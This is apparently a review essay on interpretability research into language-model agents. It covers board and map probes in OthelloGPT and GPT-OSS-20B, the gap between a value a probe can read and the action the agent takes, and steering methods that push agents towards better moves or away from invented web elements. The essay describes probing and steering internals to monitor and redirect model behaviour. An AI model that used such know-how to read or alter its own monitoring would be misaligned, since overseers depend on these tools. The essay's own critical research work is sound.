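*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. Sceptics object that it may do this with many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than a general procedure. Studies of individual neurons give this some support. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work that traced disc flipping to a neuron in an early layer, and further work that matched neurons to logical rules about the contents of particular squares. This is compatible with the probe results, since local rules can produce an accurate board, but it suggests that the board could be wrong wherever the rules have gaps.

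In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the board affects how a network learns a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small set of labelled games, and collected its labels for new games, repeating this with many random labellings. Because the labels are random, no answer for an unseen position is right or wrong, but a network that generalises by board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and should often give different labels to games that reach different positions.

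Training a transformer to predict legal Othello moves did not make it more inclined to generalise by board. On scales where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same kind of transformer without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training improved four other types of network on the first measure but made them worse on the second.

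When the networks failed, they tended to group together different boards that allowed the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such a network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

They found something similar with a transformer trained on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training set-up. The original work had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and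 it learned this poorly. With continuous coordinates and noise added to the training data, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues also restricted its input to the last few positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. Transformers can therefore learn such laws, but accurate predictions don't show which law a particular transformer has learned.

The best recent evidence for a world model in Othello comes from Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained seven language models on the game and, without labelled examples, matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models also learned features similar to one another's. This is good evidence that the board layout can be read from many models, which Vafa and colleagues don't deny.

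The two sides measure partly different things. Editing the board tests what a network uses to predict the next move, while random labels test what it carries over to a new task. A board that was only good enough for finding legal moves would pass the first test and fail the second. The training data also matters. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network trained on championship games, in which players follow strategies. The network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board, and it produced mostly invalid games when researchers swapped a few moves for other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have this problem, but Cao and colleagues found that late in a game it puts up to 7% of its probability on illegal moves. Linear probes could tell these moves from legal ones, but the researchers have not yet tested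 whether changing the activations would cause an illegal move.

### GPT-OSS-20B on a grid

Othello-GPT learned its only task from millions of examples. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map in an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose OpenAI model with public weights.

At each step the model received the whole grid as text, with one token per cell and symbols for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal. It reasoned in writing, at its "low" reasoning setting, then chose up, down, left or right. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells wide, with obstacle density from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no loops) in steps of 0.2. The researchers made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of width and density and ran the agent ten times on each grid. A move counted as optimal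 if it lay on a shortest route, as found by the standard search algorithm A*.

The agent was good at crossing grids, but got worse as they became harder. All of its moves were optimal in open rooms, compared with 67% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key to grids without a door did. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The map probes had no label for keys, so they can't help explain why the key attracted the agent.

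Unlike Othello-GPT, GPT-OSS-20B received a complete map in every prompt, and its attention heads could look up any cell at any time. Othello-GPT had to construct any board found in its activations. The map information is undoubtedly somewhere in GPT-OSS-20B's activations, so the researchers asked whether the model gathers it into a summary. They looked for this summary in the activations at three formatting tokens that mark the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning begins, and again at the end of the reasoning.

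Their probe took one of these activations and the coordinates of a cell, and labeled the cell as wall, open, agent, goal or padding (for positions outside the smaller grids). Running the probe on every cell produces what they call a cognitive map. The table below combines the probes' accuracy, taken from Arghal and colleagues' conference poster, with the agent's moves.

| Grid size | Cells correct, non-linear probe | Cells correct, linear probe | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map |
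|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9×9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11×11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13×13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15×15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 78.7% | 78.5% |

The map was imprecise. On 15×15 grids, the non-linear probe labelled the true goal cell as the goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the cells it labelled as the goal were correct, so it marked about twelve goal cells per grid. Some of this imprecision comes from how the researchers trained the probe. A grid has only one goal and many walls, so they repeated the rare examples until every label was equally common, which encourages a probe to overuse the rare labels.

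When the researchers instead took the single most likely cell, it was exactly right about 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 40% or less on the largest, though the average error stayed below two cells even on the largest grids. A random guess among the 169 inner cells of a 15×15 grid would be right less than 1% of the time, so the rough positions of the agent and the goal seem to be readable.

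### How much of the map comes from the probe

The evidence for the rest of the map is weaker than it looks from the accuracy figures, which lack a proper baseline. The example grids in the prompt have a wall around the edge, which takes up 24 of the 49 cells on a 7×7 grid. A rule based only on the grid's size could label every edge cell a wall and every other cell open. In an open room, it would get everything right except the agent and the goal, or 96% of cells. With eight inner walls, it would still get 39 cells right, or 80%, compared with 72% for the non-linear probe.

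So 70% accuracy is no evidence that the activations contain the layout. They still might, since the probe's overall accuracy was lowered somewhat in order to find the agent and the goal. It would have been useful to compare this probe with one that received only the coordinates and the size of the grid, and with one on an untrained copy of the model, the control that Li and colleagues used.

Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between their two probes that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The design of the linear probe undermines this inference. For a cell at (x, y), the probe's score for the label "goal" has the form

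score = w · h + ax + by + k

where h is the activation and w, a, b and k are learned numbers. The term w · h is the same for every cell of a given grid. If the goal moves, the activation changes and the score goes up or down everywhere at once, so the highest-scoring cell remains in the same corner of the grid. Nor could such a probe draw a wall around an open room. Each label is confined to a region without holes or dents, and a ring of walls has a hole. It would therefore fail even if the model stored the goal's row and column in the simplest possible way.

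A non-linear probe can compare the coordinates it is given with a position stored in the activation. So the activation could contain little more than the size of the grid and the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the probe could reconstruct the map from these. To test for a linear map fairly, the researchers could train a separate linear probe for each cell, as Li and colleagues did for each Othello square. One of the researchers' own results suggests that this might work. When they trained probes to predict the distance to the goal, which doesn't require coordinates as input, the average error before reasoning was 3.4 steps for the linear probe and 3.2 for the non-linear one. The linear probe explained slightly more of the variance.

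### From the map to the move

The researchers next asked whether the decoded map could explain the agent's mistakes. An agent's map might place the goal two cells to the left of its real position, and the agent might then take a sensible route to the wrong cell. The researchers compared the agent's moves with the shortest routes on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the true grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues therefore attribute a substantial share of the failures to an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

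However, the true grid predicts the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map does at every size in the table. So the true grid alone explains at least as many good moves as the decoded map alone explains mistakes. The 58% figure is also hard to interpret without a control. In open space two of the four moves are usually optimal, so a wrong map will make some mistakes look optimal by chance. Shifting the agent and the goal at random, by as much as the probe misplaces them, would have shown how often this happens.

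They suggest that the decoded map does worse because it reduces a blurred position to a single cell. When they counted a move as optimal if it suited any of several likely positions, the decoded maps did better than the true grid. But allowing more positions can only increase the number of moves that count, so random positions nearby would have raised the score too.

Even a perfect match between the map and the agent's moves would not show that the map causes the moves. The model might use the summary at the end of the prompt to choose a move, or it might reread the grid while it reasons, without using the summary. In the second case, the map and the move would agree because both come from the same text. This possibility deserves some weight because agents in another experiment seem not to use the action values that a probe can read from them.

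### Plans, before and after reasoning

To look for plans, the researchers trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. It had to predict all ten at once, because predicting them one by one could have produced a plausible route that merely continued from its own earlier guesses.

Using activations from before the written reasoning, the best version of this decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 66.5% using activations from after it. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. For longer sequences of moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, but not by much in absolute terms. The decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and all of the first seven in 3.8%.

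The researchers compare these figures with random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. This baseline is too low, because routes often continue in a straight line. If an agent repeats its previous move 60% of the time, guessing the first move at random and then repeating it will get all five right 3.2% of the time. The 7.3% result is probably still evidence that the agent represents more than its next move, but it could be representing a general direction rather than a route.

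Arghal and colleagues also tried decoders of different sizes, expecting a larger one to do better if the decoder were solving the maze itself. The two-layer decoder beat the four-layer one after the agent had reasoned. This is modest evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze, because they had only 3,000 training runs and a larger decoder can easily do worse on so little data.

After reasoning, the map was harder to decode, while the next move was easier to decode. The non-linear probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of agent and goal cells it found fell from about 84% to about 55%. The share of walls it found stayed at 68%, as expected if the probe was predicting many of them from their coordinates. The researchers interpret the change as a shift from representing the layout towards choosing the next action.

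That is plausible, but the probes cover only a few tokens. The grid is still in the model's context after it has reasoned, so the model may be able to use the layout as well as before without storing it at the last token. The distance to the goal became slightly easier to read after reasoning, which doesn't fit a general loss of spatial information. The next move also became easier to read, which is unsurprising because the model has usually settled on one by then. The researchers note that it gives its chosen action a probability close to 1. A decoder that is right two thirds of the time therefore misses much of what the model has already decided.

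### Nobody moved the goal on the map

The most direct test would be to edit the decoded map to move the goal and see whether the agent changes course. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Othello-GPT, but Arghal and colleagues did not. They did run preliminary patching experiments on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs where the two grids had no optimal move in common and the agent moved correctly on both.

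The researchers copied activations from one grid's run into the other at a single layer, both at the tokens of the grid itself and at the tokens where they had read the map. This never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it. In control pairs with the same correct move, the action stayed the same in all 144 cases, so the patching did not simply damage the model.

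Neither result is much evidence about the map. Li and colleagues expected the same failure at single layers in Othello-GPT, and GPT-OSS-20B can also reread the grid. The researchers report success when they replaced every layer at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the action, but both interventions were almost certain to work. The first gives later tokens the same information as a different prompt would, and the second includes replacing the final vector, from which the model computes its output.

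A better experiment would use the non-linear probe to change the goal's position in the activations across several layers, while preventing the model from attending to the printed grid. The map would be shown to affect the agent's moves if the agent then headed for the new position. If the agent could no longer navigate at all, the map was probably never enough to navigate by.

These results also don't show whether an agent can carry a map from one step to the next, because the harness printed a new one each time. In other runs, Arghal and colleagues hid the parts of the grid that the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found, even with its full history in the prompt. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. Both models reasoned almost entirely about their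 current position and hardly mentioned their past moves. The researchers could not tell whether a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness caused these failures, so they left hidden grids for later work.

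## Why agents repeat moves they have the information to avoid

An agent that walks back into a known dead end may have lost track of the map, misjudged its options, or ranked them correctly somewhere in its activations but failed to act on that ranking. Arghal and colleagues saw agents backtrack needlessly in partly hidden grids, which was one reason they kept the whole grid visible in their main experiments. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for the ranking directly and found that a probe could usually identify the better move even when the agent chose a worse one.

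The experiments used three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, in two environments. Grid has 1,400 maps of 5 by 5 cells. The agent sees only the four cells next to it and has 24 moves to reach the goal. The harness records every cell the agent has seen and prints the list in each prompt, so the agent doesn't have to remember the map. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1,502 tasks, such as finding a dual-band media player for under $340. The agent can make up to 15 searches and clicks, and it earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the instruction.

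Luo and colleagues counted a run as looping if the agent ever repeated a pair of actions, as in up, down, up, down.

| Model | Grid: success | Grid: runs with a loop | WebShop: mean reward | WebShop: runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 81.2% | 0.509 | 8.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 32.5% | 0.250 | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.293 | 29.4% |

The smallest model performed best on the shopping task, largely because it bought something in 76% of runs, compared with 52% for the larger Qwen model and 41% for GPT-OSS-20B. Increasing the limit to 30 steps raised GPT-OSS-20B's reward only to 0.284, and the model looped in 53% of runs.

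Newer agents loop too. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 and Gemini agents that work through software tools, and counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. They took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B and either kept or removed the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. The record helps but doesn't prevent loops, since the same model looped in 29% of runs with its full history available.

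### What makes one move better

Luo and colleagues needed a measure of how good each option was. They used action value, a term from reinforcement learning for the future result an agent can expect after taking a particular action. In Grid they defined it as

V(s, a) = −d(s_a, g)

where s is the current situation, s_a is the cell that move a leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route on the map seen so far. Cells that the agent hasn't seen count as free.

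In one run, the agent stood at (1, 1) with the goal three cells above it at (1, 4), and the cell directly above it turned out to be blocked. A move left or right would leave four steps to go, so each has a value of −4. A move down would leave six, so its value is −6.

Under this definition, every back-and-forth loop in the grid includes a mistake. Two neighbouring cells are never the same distance from the goal, so once the agent has seen what surrounds them both, one of the two moves between them must lead away from the goal. In the example, going up from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is reasonable, but going back down never is.

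A web shop has no shortest route, so the value of a click depends on what the model does afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a, then the model's own policy]

Here R is the final reward and E means the average. To estimate this average, Luo and colleagues clicked on a product, ran the model from there 40 times, and took the mean reward. They compared only the model's top choice and up to two other products that it clicked when they sampled its action 48 times. The WebShop results therefore cover only decisions where the model's choice of product varied across samples, and they exclude searches.

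### The right ranking and the wrong move

In Grid, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on 1,200 maps to estimate the values of all four moves from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They kept another 100 maps for validation and 100 for testing. In WebShop, they averaged the activations over each product's code in the list of allowed clicks, then trained a linear classifier to predict which of two products had the higher value from the difference between their averages. In both environments, they used activations from before the model had written anything.

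They compared the Grid probe with Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns to the goal as if no cell were blocked. In the example above, all three open moves leave a Manhattan distance of 4, so this baseline can't rank them. The probe did well in such states, where the agent must go around a known obstacle. For WebShop, the baseline was word overlap with the shopping instruction, with rare words counting for more, which is a strong baseline for a shopping task. The probe ranked roughly 80% of pairs correctly.

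Next, they checked the probe and the model's preferred action against the better option in the same states:

| Environment and model | Both right | Only policy right | Only probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
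| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In the first row, Qwen2.5-7B preferred a worse move in 58.6% of states (58.3 + 0.3). The probe identified the better move in more than 99% of those states (58.3 of the 58.6 points). Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

The difference between 58.3% and 1.8% is not additional evidence, because it follows from the overall accuracies. The probe was right in 97.9% of states and the policy in 41.4%, and the difference between these totals always equals the difference between the two middle columns. The Grid rows show that a probe could recover a nearly perfect ranking while the agent played badly.

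The WebShop rows allow a better test. If the model relied on the value information that the probe reads, the probe should be more accurate when the model chooses well. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right in 83% of the good choices and 86% of the bad ones, and it was not clearly more accurate on good choices for either of the other two models. All three models picked the better product 49% to 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

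### Whether the model or the probe ranks the moves

A linear probe can't plan a route, but it may be able to pick the right move without one. The Grid prompt states the agent's position, the goal and which neighbouring cells are blocked. A probe could add points for moving towards the goal and subtract a penalty if the next cell is an obstacle. With a penalty of 10, the moves in the example would score 3 − 10 = −7 for up, 0 for left and right, and −3 for down. This rule correctly selects a sideways move, where Manhattan distance gives a tie, and it doesn't estimate the remaining route.

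Such a rule would fail at longer walls. Luo and colleagues also trained a linear readout to estimate every grid cell's distance to the goal at once. It was much more accurate than Manhattan distance for cells where obstacles force a detour, which makes it less likely that the probe only combined facts about neighbouring cells. But a second linear readout recovered 96% to 98% of the labels on the observed map, and on a 5 by 5 grid even a crude combination of obstacles and positions could rank many moves correctly.

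Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes to recover hidden facts about an opponent from language models that were playing games. They also ran a control that would help here, training the same kind of linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt. This predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is nearly just a count of past actions. It stayed near chance on quantities that need more computation, such as the game's equilibrium, so the models had done some of that computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also testing probes on a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did for Othello-GPT, because probes often succeed on such networks too. Luo and colleagues report neither control.

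*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that language models represent value. It describes a small set of neurons whose activity predicts the expected value of a model's current state. But predicting the value of the current state is easier than comparing several possible moves.

Sobotka and colleagues argue that a gap between belief and action doesn't depend on whether the probe has found the model's own representation. In their matrix games, playing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The same reasoning covers Grid, but it proves less there than it seems to, because a route planner could read the map straight from the prompt and play perfectly without showing that the model had evaluated its moves. The probe result is more informative than the planner's play only if the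 model, rather than the probe, did most of the computing. That seems likely for the detours but hasn't been tested against a good linear baseline.

### Why the best probe can steer badly

If the ranking is in the activations, strengthening it might improve the model's choices. Luo and colleagues first tried editing the activations along the probe's directions, by just enough to change the probe's output by the desired amount. This hardly affected the model's choices at any layer.

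A probe can read a value exactly even when editing the activation along the probe's direction has no effect on later layers. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is a product's value plus the length of its description, and the second is the length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the value exactly, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). But when only the value rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which a change in value alone never produces. If later layers act on the sum of the two numbers, the edit has no effect on them, while the natural change raises the sum by 1.

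Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers. Σ describes how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe like (1, −1) above, which cancels out irrelevant variation, and a very large λ gives Δμ itself. In three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering a concept was always closer to Δμ than the best direction for reading it. On truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did when both disturbed unrelated text equally. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ.

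*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases steered the model only weakly and made it refuse or repeat itself. Steering with an average of several probes worked much better.

Luo and colleagues' alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns how activations change when values change. In Grid they took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one and blocked in the other. In WebShop they took pairs of products on the same page. They then fitted a matrix B:

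B = argmin_B Σᵢ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ_B‖B‖²

For pair i, Δhᵢ is the difference in activations and Δvᵢ the difference in value, which is four numbers in Grid (one per move) and one in WebShop. The weights wᵢ stop situations with many pairs from dominating, and the last term keeps B small. To steer, they choose a change in value δv that favours the better action and add

d = B δv

to the activation, multiplied by a strength α. In the two-number example, if description length were unrelated to value across the pairs, B would come out close to (1, 0), the direction that the probe missed.

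Luo and colleagues measured success by how fast the log-probability of the better action rose relative to the other action's as they increased α. Natural Value Transport produced a consistent rise in the later layers of all three models. Part of its advantage over the original probe edit came from being a larger edit. When they made the two edits equally large, the probe direction also worked at some layers, but the pattern wasn't consistent across the two environments. Random directions of the same size didn't reproduce the effect consistently.

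A shuffled version of B also failed, but the failure means something different in each environment. In Grid, the shuffling mismatched the value changes and the activation changes before B was fitted, so the failure indicates that the correct pairing mattered. In WebShop, the shuffling scrambled B's coordinates after a normal fit. This amounts to testing another random direction, so its failure can't show that the original worked because of value.

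When value is a single number, B is just a weighted sum of activation differences, with more weight on pairs that differ more in value. This makes it closely related to Δμ, and a comparison with plain Δμ would have shown whether the added complexity helps.

A more important uncertainty is what B contains. Blocking a cell changes the map, the values and, quite possibly, the move the model is about to make, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may affect more than value. In later layers, Natural Value Transport might therefore work by promoting a move directly. One could check this by steering with a simple vector for each move, such as the average activation before the agent goes right minus the average before it goes left. If this worked equally well, the success of Natural Value Transport would give no reason to think that value plays any part in the choice.

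### Steering whole runs

Luo and colleagues then built a controller that steered the agents as they acted. At each step, it used the probe to pick the best action and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. On the 100 test maps, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 0.14 to 0.30. GPT-OSS-20B went from 0.58 to 0.64 and Qwen2.5-32B from 0.59 to 0.68, but with so few maps these smaller gains could be partly luck.

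The WebShop evaluation included only runs in which the agent had a choice of products. Mean reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.417 to 0.458 for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.473 to 0.501 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect on loops varied by model and environment. The share of Grid runs with a loop fell from 85% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and by 5 and 9 points for the other two models. In WebShop it fell by at most about one point, perhaps because the controller had no influence over repeated searches. The smallest agent still looped in most of its runs, even with a probe that almost always identifies the better move.

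The Grid gains are harder to interpret because the harness replaced any proposed move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the highest-scoring valid move. Luo and colleagues don't say whether this score came from the probe or the model, or whether the unsteered agents had the same help. If the probe supplied the score, or if the rule applied only to steered runs, some of the improvement came from the harness choosing moves. Running the unsteered agent with the same rule would settle this. The rule also hides any increase in such moves caused by steering, because the reported rate of invalid Grid moves, which is close to zero, counts only answers the harness could not parse.

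The controller also brings in outside knowledge, because its probe learned from correct shortest routes. A planner that read the map from the prompt could have issued the same commands. The better outcomes show that steering the agent towards good moves helps, but they don't show that the agent's own evaluation would have produced the same improvement if it were properly connected to its choice of moves.

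Training can reduce loops further. Chen and colleagues used each looping action as a bad example and the agent's next different, non-looping action as a good one. With a harness that summarised long histories, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For that model, loops seem to have been more a result of being stuck than the cause. For Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with a loop fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had earlier described a "knowing-doing gap" in simple games such as noughts and crosses, and narrowed it with reinforcement learning.

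### How far the gap extends

Grid and WebShop are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Luo and colleagues fitted separate probes and steering maps for each environment, so their results don't show that a model uses the same representation of value in every environment. The probes also read a single step at a time. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a case study of web agents, points out that the relevant computation may be spread over many steps.

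The prompts may also have widened the gap, because they told the Qwen models to answer at once, without explanation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that reasoning helps GPT-OSS-20B act on the beliefs a probe can decode. Their agent had to fetch a key and open a door on a 9 by 9 grid. They inferred how much it valued each state from its choices, then calculated how much value its action lost compared with the best action under its decoded beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced an immediate answer and 0.268 with reasoning, although the agent's position was harder to decode after reasoning. The inferred values predicted only 45% of the agent's held-out actions after reasoning, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Three cases show a gap without relying on those values, because the model correctly reported that a wall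 blocked its way and then walked into it.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the agent's action by editing its activations. Adding a steering vector near the end of its reasoning produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing the full activations of the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in 21% of pairs. Adding a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct worked far more often. The model switched in every case where its eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was 0.95 or more. Changing a few activations is a less thorough edit than adding text, because the model can still use its earlier reasoning. The failed edits are therefore only weak evidence that the agent ignores the information.

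The same caution applies to the results of Sobotka and colleagues, who steered the models with their probes' own weights. In the matrix games, this brought the models' strategies closer to the intended ones in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that beliefs only weakly influence actions. Given what Sadeghi and Becker found, the weak effect may be due more to the choice of steering direction than to a weak link between beliefs and actions.

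In a task without an agent, Yan and Yao's *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) tested whether the attention heads that best reveal a property also have the most effect on the model's output. They trained a probe on each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish safe from vulnerable code. They then switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time, and measured the effect on the model's preference for safe code. Among these heads, probe rank had almost no correlation with effect for five types of vulnerability (0.072 at most), and the most influential head never ranked in the top 60. The test left out the other 768 heads, so probe accuracy could still help find important heads across the whole model.

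Steering at influential heads cut the rate of cross-site scripting flaws, which let attackers run code in other people's browsers, from 54.9% to 17.6%. Steering at heads chosen by probe accuracy cut it only to 52.9%. For a flaw in how programs load stored data, the two methods were much closer, at 19.6% and 23.5%. Steering at influential heads also often affected the quality of the code. For one type of flaw, it lowered the share of working programs from 73% to 54%.

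Learned features raise the same problem. *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a note that Anthropic presents as preliminary, describes two features that were both active on the word "green" and promoted similar words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. To find out why, they looked at which later features each one affected. The second feature affected features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

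They then tested whether such connections could predict which feature in a group of three to five similar ones would steer the model. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, where a score of 0 meant always putting the right one first and 0.5 meant guessing. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features. This is a modest improvement, based on only ten groups. The colour codes are more useful to anyone who steers an agent at one step and sees no effect, because the same direction may matter when the agent faces a different decision.

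## Why a web agent clicks on things that are not on the page

The agents in the grid and the web shop mostly made poor choices among real options. On ordinary websites, agents also try to use buttons and search boxes that aren't there. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* applies most of the standard methods to this error in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. It extends an experiment from a position paper in which Aghzal and colleagues argued that such methods may need substantial changes before they can explain agents.

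The agent worked on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, and took up to ten steps per task. At each step, the harness gave it a simplified text version of the page and a list of available actions. Each action had a type, such as clicking or typing, and a selector, which is a piece of code that identifies an element of the page. The prompt included an instruction in capital letters to choose only from this list. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy out an action, changing only the text to type and a short explanation.

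In 300 runs the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them, or about 675, weren't on the list. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The agent tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into an element with this selector:

`//input[contains(@placeholder,"Search make, model, or keyword")]`

The selector describes an input box that displays those words, but the list contained no such box. The agent could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top of the page instead. This was the most common kind of error: the agent looked for a "Search", "Explore" or "Find" element that the page didn't have.

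The 32.6% may also include copying errors, because any action not on the list counted as an error. In their position paper, Aghzal and colleagues give the example of an agent that picked the right sightseeing tour but left out a closing bracket. They call this a surface-level failure, because the agent made the right choice but wrote it incorrectly. They call the invented search box a trajectory-level failure, because the agent went wrong in deciding what to do. The harness could also have left a real element off the list. These errors have different causes, and the study doesn't report how much of the 32.6% each accounts for.

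### Predicting the error

The researchers trained linear probes to tell errors from valid actions at three points. In the CarMax run, these would be the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything; the start of the selector, after the model had written its thought and the action type; and the start of the selector's text, just before "Search". They kept all the steps of a run together when they split the data and tested the probes on 356 actions.

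The probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, and the signal was stronger at the later points. The researchers conclude that the model has already committed to the error before it writes a word. Other work has found similar early signals. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes could predict whether a task required a tool, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reviews evidence that models commit to later words before writing them.

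But an error can be predictable before the model has decided anything. Suppose half of all pages have no search box, and the agent makes an error on 60% of those pages and 20% of the others. A probe that detected only whether the page had a search box, and nothing about the model's decision, would predict errors with an AUC of 0.71.

Resampling from the end of the prompt could distinguish the two possibilities, because the activations there are the same each time the model restarts. If the model has already committed to an error, it should make that error in nearly every restart. If it invents an element in half of the restarts and chooses a real one in the rest, the probe has detected a risk of error rather than a commitment to one.

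The results at the start of the selector need a different control: a classifier that sees only the words the model has just written. The probe did well there even at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, so it may have relied on shallow clues in those words, such as whether the model had chosen to click or to type. Comparing the probe with this classifier would show how much the activations add.

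The evidence about the model's intended action is stronger. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which words that layer favours. At the start of the selector's text, the later layers favoured "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore" in error cases and words from the page in valid cases. Layer 24 often favoured the Chinese word for "search" before later layers favoured the English one. An English-language page is unlikely to have supplied the Chinese word, so this fits the researchers' view that the model forms a general idea of the action to take but fails to connect it to the page.

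### Steering the agent back to the list

To test whether the probe's direction affects the action, the researchers turned its weights into a steering vector:

v = −(w / σ) / ‖w / σ‖

w is the list of probe weights, and σ is how much each number in the activation varied in the training data. Dividing by σ converts the weights back to the original scale of the activations. The minus sign makes the vector point towards valid actions, and the denominator gives it a length of 1. The researchers then added the vector at several strengths.

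| Strength | Start of selector, layer 17: errors corrected | Valid actions spoilt | End of prompt, layer 18: errors corrected | Valid actions spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 1.5% |
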